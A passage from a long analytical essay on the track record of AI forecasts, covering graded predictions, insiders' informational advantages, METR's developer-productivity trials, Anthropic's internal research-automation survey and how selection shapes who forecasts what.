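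If the title was a forecast that progress would stall, it was wrong, because test scores have risen greatly since 2022. The warning about reliability has proved much more accurate, as OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks. The claim about symbols is harder to judge. Lean follows explicit rules, so Marcus can fairly describe the new mathematical proofs as the combination he asked for. But neural networks came up with much of the mathematics, which is more than he expected of them.

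Marcus's clearest mistake was also about mathematics. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said it was "likely" that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year. Todd dates the forecast to July and reports that Marcus called it "pure fantasy". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 14 months after the forecast. "Pure fantasy" implies a probability near zero, yet something close to what Schmidt described happened almost on schedule. A strict judge could still object that the proof came two months late, or that a world-class mathematician also decides which problems are worth solving.

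Marcus has a better record on a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They have a bet, still open, on whether AI will manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, and jessicata marked that correct. One commenter thought that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could probably do one of the tasks, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Adding reading comprehension, which jessicata thought AI could perhaps pass, would bring the total to only two.

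Marcus deserves credit for making a forecast that could have proved wrong, but its success is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose that someone who expects AGI by 2030 would have given Marcus's forecast an 85% chance of coming true, and someone who expects AGI after 2050 would have given it 98%. The likelihood ratio is 98/85, or about 1.15, so the result should barely change a reader's view of which of them is right. Forecasts that something will not happen soon usually come true, whoever makes them. If AGI arrives in 2035, a critic who has said "not this year" every January since 2020 will have been right 15 times and wrong once. A developer who said "this year" each time would have the opposite record, and neither would have helped anyone predict the date.

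LeCun has made riskier claims, about what language models can never learn. In a January 2022 podcast interview, he argued that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Either text contains more about the physical world than LeCun thought, or models can infer what it leaves out. His broader point is about acting in the physical world, and a chatbot's correct answer about a table doesn't test that. AI Forecast Ledger lists as pending his prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away.

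In talks in 2023 he added a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course and that the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right at the end is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that generate text one token at a time were doomed. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes, wrongly, that a model can never recover from an error. Models can correct some mistakes a few lines later, and programs such as Lean catch others. The weaker claim that models fail more often at long tasks than at short ones is still true, and it is why METR can measure a time horizon.

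### How the authors of AI 2027 grade it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Not all of its authors considered that the most likely date. Lifland, a co-author, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030.

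Early in 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65%, so a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

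These authors are grading their own work, and some of their choices affect the result a lot. They averaged the grades by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the predictions directly would have given them a better mark, a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Their handling of time horizons is more favorable to them. Progress was 66% as fast as their originally published graph had predicted. They then found an error in that graph, and compared with a central trajectory from their model, progress was 104% as fast. But readers of the original graph saw only the faster forecast.

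When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again later in 2026, it estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. By then the authors had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the miss on SWE-bench. They disclosed this, but the two grades aren't comparable, and a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from faster progress. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors acknowledged that this hadn't happened. Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. They wonder whether they chose a poor measure of it. They may have, but a forecaster can raise that doubt after almost any miss.

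An outside blog, Second Thoughts, checked the grades. In reply, one of the scenario's authors explained that the very low mark for how much AI speeds up research came mostly from a change to the starting point. The authors had decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they first thought, which partly explains why reality is behind the scenario.

### Todd's rule for company leaders

Todd compared several groups in October and concluded that, for the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, "and only a little". He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

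Some of the forecasts above can be set against that range.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code (counting only Anthropic's) | 6 months | more than 14 months | more than 2.3 |
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians (if Navier–Stokes counts) | 12 months | 14 months | 1.2 |
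| *AI 2027*, by its authors' two grades | 12 months | 13 to 18 months | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The three recent forecasts are compatible with Todd's rule so far, but only one came from someone running an AI company at the time. The table also leaves out forecasts that have not come true in any form, such as Musk's.

Todd has a stake in the answer, because many readers accused him of falling for company leaders' hype in his March 2025 article. He also chose an 18-month period that began around the time of that article, and progress during that period was unusually fast. A period that went back to the late 2010s would have included Hinton's forecast.

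Todd also looked back over 18 months, so he could not have found a forecast that came true after 30. The rule's upper limit of 18 months may therefore reflect the length of his window as much as the leaders' accuracy. If a leader said "six months" in spring 2026, the event could still be a year away without breaking the rule. The rule is also a poor guide to longer forecasts, because there is no evidence that a ratio based on short forecasts holds for long ones. It turns Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years into a range from 2028 to 2035.

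### Why these records mislead

Todd and jessicata reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same period. jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025 and found nine false or probably false, and eight of those nine overestimated AI progress. On AI Forecast Ledger, only one of the five settled forecasts came true. The panels, by contrast, mostly underestimated progress. The difference comes largely from whose forecasts each person collected. AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and jessicata acknowledges that people who make striking near-term forecasts tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

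Marking a prediction true or false also doesn't show how far off it was. jessicata's list includes a 2024 forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marked it false, but an OpenAI system apparently solved one about eight months after the deadline. The median researcher's forecast in that December's AI Impacts survey was about 28 years too late. Someone who counted only hits and misses would rank McLau below a critic who correctly ruled out 2025 but expected no solution this century.

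Other forecasts are too vague to grade. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In May 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's chart was 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. But Schrittwieser hadn't specified a success rate, and the horizon is longer at lower rates. Anthropic expects "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. As one of jessicata's commenters noticed, the company says only that these systems can handle tasks of hours, days or weeks, while the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years. So Anthropic and its critics could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

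Even a precise forecast that comes true can be a bad reason to trust the forecaster. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) examined forecasts of interest rates and inflation that economists had given the Wall Street Journal, and found that those who had correctly called an extreme outcome were worse forecasters overall. Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw a burst of high inflation. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a California clothing maker who couldn't keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

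An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 80 careful forecasters and 20 bold ones. Before a crash, 5% of the careful forecasters and 30% of the bold ones predict it. In ordinary years, 1% of the careful forecasters and 25% of the bold ones predict a crash anyway. After a real crash, four careful forecasters and six bold ones can claim to have seen it coming, so most of those who were right are bold. Yet a careful forecaster's warning is stronger evidence of a crash, with a likelihood ratio of 5 (5% divided by 1%) compared with 1.2 for a bold forecaster's. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls, and she applies this caution to people who foresaw a hugely successful new technology.

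This is a reason for caution about Schmidt, and about any critic who becomes famous for predicting a crash in AI investment. It applies less neatly to Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecast of the next five years, *What 2026 Looks Like*, made a long series of specific predictions. Readers can count his misses as well as his hits, which they can't do with a single quotation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, claims that he "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. American limits on chip exports to China came in 2022, about two years earlier than he expected. AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy that same year, about three years earlier than he expected, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Some caution still applies to him, because many people have written about the future of AI and readers naturally remember the one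 whose account turned out best.

Inflation forecasting may also be a poor model for AI forecasting. If a consensus is usually about right, people who depart from it will usually be wrong. But on AI benchmarks, people who expected faster progress than the consensus have been right more than once, though their successes all depend on the same trend.

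## What do AI developers know that outside researchers do not?

Company leaders' forecasts have a mixed record, but people still ask for them, partly because developers see new models before anyone else does. How much this early access helps depends on what developers see, how long it stays private and what they are trying to predict. Someone who tested a model in July knew a good deal about what the public would be using in September, but not much more than anyone else about AI in 2035.

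### How long each advantage lasts

Companies used several of their 2026 models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI's September account of its research includes experiments with its Astra model from 20 July, at least six weeks before the first customers got access on 3 September. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview by March, when the company polled them about it, according to the news site gentic.news. Anthropic published the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks, in April. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks Anthropic probably had Opus 4.6, which came out in February, before the end of 2025.

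OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a more striking case. The agents took less than four days to produce it, so the result may not have been secret for long. But OpenAI published the proof without releasing the model, so outsiders still couldn't find out what else the model could do or how often it failed.

Research results can stay private for longer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him the company could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024. By his account, insiders had more than a year's notice of a method that later raised scores in mathematics and programming. He was writing three years later, though, and people tend to remember the exciting early results that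 led to later successes.

Companies also have records of how their own staff use AI, which outsiders see only when a company publishes them. Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, its coding agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgment about which goals to choose.

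Outsiders can learn a little from public code about how much AI speeds up developers' work. Epoch AI examined changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. But the analysis covers only one product, and outsiders can't repeat it on OpenAI's private research code.

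Finally, developers know how they divide their computing power and how much more they plan to buy. OpenAI disclosed that after it restricted Astra in August, the computing power going to trial-and-error training of Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. The amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Outsiders can calculate from these figures that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, but they couldn't have known this before the disclosure. They can see big data centers being built, but they can't tell from the construction what a company will train there.

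| What developers see first | Rough lead over outsiders | What it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do | One to three months | Present abilities, the next test scores |
| A new method that works, or a large training run that fails | A few months to more than a year | Whether a trend will continue over the next year or two |
| How staff use AI, and how often it fails them | Until the company publishes | How much AI speeds up research |
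| Plans for computing power | Perhaps a year | How long progress that depends on computing power can last |

These rough estimates come from a few cases that companies chose to disclose, which may not include the longest-kept secrets. A three-month lead helps a lot with a six-month forecast, leaving only three months to predict, but it still leaves 33 months of a three-year forecast. A 15-month lead would leave 21 months of the three-year forecast.

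AI Digest's FrontierMath forecasts jumped after OpenAI announced o3, which shows how useful inside information can be. Anyone at OpenAI who knew the model's score earlier could have made the same correction before the public did.

### The case against deferring to insiders

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to people in the industry. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, who had been perhaps the best-known advocate of making models bigger, now said the age of scaling was over. The essay treats this sudden reversal as a sign that insiders had been guessing like everyone else.

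Narayanan and colleagues accept that companies have private information but estimate that it puts them "at most a few months" ahead, because many companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their models. They hold that universities have just as much technical expertise, and that crude extrapolation doesn't require much anyway. They add that insiders have a poor forecasting record and a commercial interest in what they say. They point out that insiders used to hint at alarming secrets, but the whistleblowers who came forward turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else.

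The companies' models still perform about equally well. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reports that in March 2026 the best models of four companies were within 22 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, so the first would win about 53% of votes against the fourth. However, the gap between the best model that anyone can download and the best private one had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. The argument that outsiders can study nearly the same technology was therefore strongest around the time of the essay.

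Leaderboards mostly compare public models, so a small gap between companies doesn't mean a small gap between companies and outsiders. If four developers each have an unreleased model that is six months ahead of anything on the market, they are level with one another but six months ahead of a university. Pachocki's account suggests that OpenAI had known about reasoning models for more than a year when it released o1-preview, three months before the essay appeared. The estimate of "at most a few months" looks about right for finished models but too short for new methods.

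The claim about expertise has held up better, and the essay itself is evidence for it. Narayanan and colleagues had a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research from the accompanying code. The best agent scored 38% with an ordinary model but only 24% with a new reasoning model. Using only public information, the team identified two likely causes of the lower score and thought both looked fairly easy to fix. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from about 20% on this kind of test in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later.

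But researchers can understand a technology without being able to experiment with it. The essay mentions that many researchers outside the big companies had felt there was little to do except wait for the next model. A professor may understand the training of large models as well as anyone at OpenAI and still not know whether the company's training run last month worked.

Narayanan and colleagues mainly cite the industry's optimism about self-driving cars as evidence of insiders' poor record, and they call for a systematic study of insiders' predictions. Neither side has been consistently more accurate since then, because company leaders have often predicted advances too early and expert panels too late. Insiders do have a commercial interest, which is a reason to discount what they say but doesn't show that they know nothing.

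Another reason to think inside information matters is that Eli Lifland changed his mind after METR's October assessment of Anthropic. He may have overreacted, but he thought he had learned something he couldn't get from public benchmarks.

The essay's advice is most persuasive for predictions about how AI will affect society, which is where the essay argues for it most strongly. Knowing a model's abilities a few months early does little to help anyone predict how quickly hospitals or law firms will adopt it. The advice is weakest for forecasts of what AI will be able to do within the next year or so.

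### Makers, users and the certainty trough

Even people with private information can be too sure of what it means. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, rejects the idea that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it. The engineers who produce knowledge about a technology by designing and testing it are fairly uncertain about it, because they know which assumptions went into the tests. Uncertainty dips to its lowest point, the trough of the title, among people one step away from that work, who are committed to the technology and rely on it but see the results mainly in summary. It rises again among people who distrust the institutions involved or favor a different technology.

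AI companies employ people at different points on this graph. An engineer who spends the week working out why a training run failed belongs with the makers. The chief executive usually gets the engineers' findings in a briefing and has told investors and the public that the technology will work, and so is much closer to MacKenzie's committed users. Some leaders, including Dario Amodei, used to be researchers, but they now do a different job. Critics such as LeCun, who is building a company around another approach, fit the far side of the graph, where MacKenzie's pattern would lead us to expect doubt regardless of the latest results.

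Pachocki, who was close to the experiments, is a partial exception. He writes that after the 2023 results he and a colleague spent the night trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. An engineer can be unsure about a particular system and still be confident about where the field is going.

MacKenzie's certainty trough describes only how certain people are, so a developer's doubts don't prove that a system is bad. But it does suggest asking whether a speaker ran the test or only heard about it. A chief executive's confidence in a model is weaker evidence than a report from its engineers about which tasks it still fails.

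Engineers at AI companies write much of their code with their own models. Having built those models may not help them estimate how much the models speed up their work, since they are judging their own productivity.

### What programmers believed and what METR measured

METR tested this kind of judgment in a randomized trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, averaging about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5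 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, asked them to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The last column shows what each estimate implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
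| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterward | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI made the programmers slower, but after weeks of using it they still believed it had made them faster. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, so they were not bad at estimating time in general. But they never saw the same task done both ways, so ordinary experience couldn't correct their belief about AI. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier companies, did no better than the economists.

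Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, but more time prompting it, waiting for it and checking what it had written. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues caution that the programmers knew their projects unusually well and that the projects were large, with strict standards, so AI might have helped someone starting a small program from scratch.

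The slowdown found in the first study is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first study, completed more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

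METR considers both figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If AI saves a programmer 60% of the time on four of ten equally long tasks and 10% on the other six, the true saving is 30%, but a trial that includes only the six will measure 10%. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates, though the cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have changed who took part.

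The first trial's finding about programmers' beliefs is more durable than its finding about their speed, because better tools could make their optimism correct without making them any better at judging their own speed. An engineer's claim that AI has doubled her output is good evidence that she finds it useful, but weak evidence of how much faster she works.

### How developers measure their own research

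Companies have tried to replace such impressions with data. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and that no area it measured had reached AL5. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

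The 26% describes who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If that work used to take 26% of research time and now took none, with the rest unchanged, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speedup could be higher because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower if staff now give Claude tasks that nobody would have bothered to do before.

OpenAI's claim to have an "automated research intern" is harder to check, because the company set the goal, chose the measurements and decided that it had succeeded. OpenAI defined the term without specifying how many research tasks the system must complete or how often it may fail. The definition also includes tasks that would take a person days, but OpenAI's most specific figure on human help is for tasks of four to eight hours.

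An AI system also judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Suppose 60 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the true rate would be 60% if all the uncertain tasks had failed. OpenAI acknowledges that its methods are preliminary and notes that its researchers were running more experiments than ever partly because they had more computing power.

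A company's data can also support quite different conclusions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate what this meant for researchers' output:

increase in output = (increase in code)^(share of time previously spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in lines of code multiplies their output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, but it depends on whether a line of code is still worth as much. In METR's first trial, programmers seem to have written between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they used AI. Dividing 8 by Kwa's middle estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the increase in output to about 2.1. Kwa's best guess is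 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis.

Anthropic's research staff gave a higher number in the March poll, where the median respondent of 130 estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview. Yet in April, the company wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. These statements can all be true, because progress also depends on computing power. Under one formula that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive with the same computing power makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. But a reader who saw only one of the numbers could conclude that AI had sped up Anthropic's research eightfold, fourfold or less than twofold.

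Staff opinion has also directly informed safety decisions. Anthropic requires stricter safeguards for AI that can automate research. By February 2026, its latest model, Opus 4.6, was too capable for most of the company's tests of this ability to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

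METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the employees' answers were less clear than the reported result. Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection, but one of them never directly answered the question. The lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was also very broad. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

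The survey's wording may have influenced the answers too. Staff read that their answers would help decide whether the model crossed the threshold, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might lead employees to understate what the model could do, so a developer's internal evidence won't always overstate what its models can do. METR agreed that the model couldn't automate research, but based this mainly on its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation in the months since the model's release.

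### What outside access would add

METR could make these criticisms only because Anthropic gave it the survey questions and other private material. Even so, METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. It had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, though it didn't veto or redact anything. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

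Both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders closer access in September 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic intends to embed evaluators from several organizations and let them see internal systems and data much as its own employees do. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. The evaluators were not yet in place when Anthropic published its index on 17 September.

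Such evaluators could check much of what readers now have to take on trust. They could rate a random sample of Anthropic's work records and see whether they also get 26%. At OpenAI, they could look at the tasks with uncertain outcomes and count how many had failed. They could survey staff anonymously, with more than 16 respondents and an option for probabilities below 1%. They could also record what an unreleased model can do on a given date, which would eventually show how far ahead of the public the companies are.

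Access alone wouldn't show how fast the research would have gone without AI. Evaluators would need an experiment to measure that, and METR has already found that programmers resist working without AI even when it pays them. METR has suggested shorter, better-paid trials, or having each person work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. A company competing with rivals may not want to have some of its researchers work without AI.

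Readers would also depend on what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, so readers can see METR's conclusion about the pace of research but can't check most of the best evidence for it.

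## Who becomes a developer, a critic or a quoted expert?

Private information is one possible reason why developers forecast faster progress than other researchers. But they might do so even without it, because people choose where to work partly according to what they already believe about AI. A researcher who thinks AGI is ten years away has a strong reason to join a company trying to build it, while one who thinks it is a century away may prefer to work on something else.

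### How hiring alone can create a majority

Suppose that 1,000 researchers have all read the same papers and that 200 of them, or 20%, expect AGI within ten years. Frontier companies hire 6% of those 200 and 1% of the other 800, so people who expect AGI soon are six times as likely to join. The companies get 12 researchers who expect it soon and 8 who don't. So 60% of the new staff hold a view that only 20% of the field holds, though nobody has changed their mind or seen any new evidence. The odds give the same result:

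odds among those who join = (20/80) × 6 = 1.5, or 60%

Promotion can repeat the effect. If people who expect AGI within ten years are also six times as likely to end up running a company, the odds rise to 9 to 1. Then 90% of leaders will expect AGI within ten years, even though four out of five researchers in the field do not.

A reader who knew the factor of six could undo the effect of hiring by dividing the staff's odds by it. If 60% of a company's staff expected AGI soon, the odds would fall from 1.5 to 0.25, or 20%, which matches the field. If 90% expected it, the odds would fall from 9 to 1.5, or 60%, so hiring alone couldn't explain their views. But nobody has measured the factor, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a factor of three, 60% of staff would correspond to 33% of the field.

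Hiring changes the universities much less, because the companies took only 20 people out of 1,000. Of the 980 who remain, 188 expect AGI soon, which is still 19%. But universities may select people in other ways. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another participant said that academics who talk about AI rapidly improving itself risk looking like crackpots. If these attitudes drove half of the 188 into other careers, but none of the other 792, the share who expect AGI soon would fall to 11%.

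Selection is strongest among critics, since few people build a career on disputing claims they believe. If 16 of the 800 doubters become public critics and none of the other 200 do, every critic will be a doubter. That would be true whether the evidence for fast progress was weak or strong, so a reader can learn almost nothing from agreement among critics. A reader might learn more from a change in the number of critics, especially if well-informed people started or stopped doubting.

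Selection can mislead even when everyone is honest and careful, as AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2050 and researchers' guesses are spread evenly between 2030 and 2070. The average guess is exactly right. But if only people who guess before 2040 join companies, the average there will be 2035, and if only people who guess after 2060 become critics, their average will be 2065, so each group's average will be off by 15 years.

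### What comparisons between groups have found

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is easier to achieve than the "every task" standard in the AI Impacts surveys. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI, and how likely HLMI was to end in an existential catastrophe.

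| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by (median) | Far beyond humans within 30 years (median) | Catastrophe (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

People who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) eight to ten years earlier than the other respondents. The groups differed more about how to achieve HLMI and what would follow it than about when it would arrive. In the AGI group, 46% thought that copying a whole brain in software could contribute to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did.

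The poll's overall median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, partly because that group supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Giving each group's median equal weight would move the date to 2047.

The philosophy conference included many skeptics of claims about easy progress, and Hubert Dreyfus was a keynote speaker. Yet its respondents' median date was slightly earlier than those of the two mainstream technical groups. Dreyfus refused to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Surveys that ask when something will happen tend to miss people who reject the question, so the philosophers' median may leave out the strongest doubters.

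The gap is wider in the public predictions AI Impacts compared, which come from the collection Armstrong and Sotala used, than in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The difference was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic. In another analysis, AI Impacts guessed that selecting people for optimism moves the median about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary statements moves it earlier by less than a decade. The second effect may help explain the wider gap, since the people in Müller and Bostrom's poll answered because they were asked.

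In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about AI that automates AI research. The seven at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while the nine academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to come up with original ideas. But only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics like "intelligence explosion", so the academics had probably thought more about the subject than most of their peers. Anthropic's Claude, which is not a neutral party, sorted the transcripts into categories.

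The much larger LEAP panel shows no such divide. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of its four professional groups, and only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues suggest that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic than other experts.

However, only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for leading AI companies, so the panel could easily miss a large difference between them and everyone else. Suppose that 60% of those 20 expected AGI within ten years, as in the worked case, and that 20% of everyone else did. About 30% of the whole industry group would then expect it, 10 percentage points more than among computer scientists, but with groups of this size the margin of error on that gap would be about 14 points. Staff at the top AI laboratories,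 a broader category, were also less willing to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who replied. Murphy and colleagues gave the laboratory staff's answers extra weight to compensate, which made little difference to the overall results.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also found more disagreement within groups than between them. They asked how likely AI progress was to be slow up to 2030. Economists gave an average of 39% and superforecasters 45%, while the middle half of the AI experts gave answers ranging from 17% to 60%. The AI expert group combined 27 people from AI companies with 25 policy researchers, so the published averages don't separate the views of company staff from those of policy researchers.

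The groups in that survey disagreed more about the economy. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected American output to be growing by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. The AI experts' higher forecast, on a subject economists know better, could reflect their understanding of what rapid progress would mean or the enthusiasm that drew them to AI.

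People may also choose where to work based on what they hope or fear about AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI professionals, safety researchers mostly said humanity should build AGI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. The comparison is weak because fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry and about ten in safety. Still, someone who hopes AGI is close may join a company, someone who fears it is close may join a safety group, and both may then predict early dates for its arrival.

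### Who leaves, who gets invited and what gets repeated

Departures can strengthen the original selection. In the worked case, the companies began with 12 people who expected AGI soon and 8 who didn't. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave each year, about 9.7 of the first group and 3.9 of the second will remain after two years. The share who expect AGI soon rises from 60% to 71%, again without anyone changing their mind.

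People also leave because they think AI is advancing too fast. Departures like Hinton's from Google lower the share of company staff who expect rapid progress, while departures like LeCun's from Meta raise it. Field and colleagues interviewed four former employees of frontier companies and found mixed views on the path to automated research, but four people are too few to show which kind of departure is more common.

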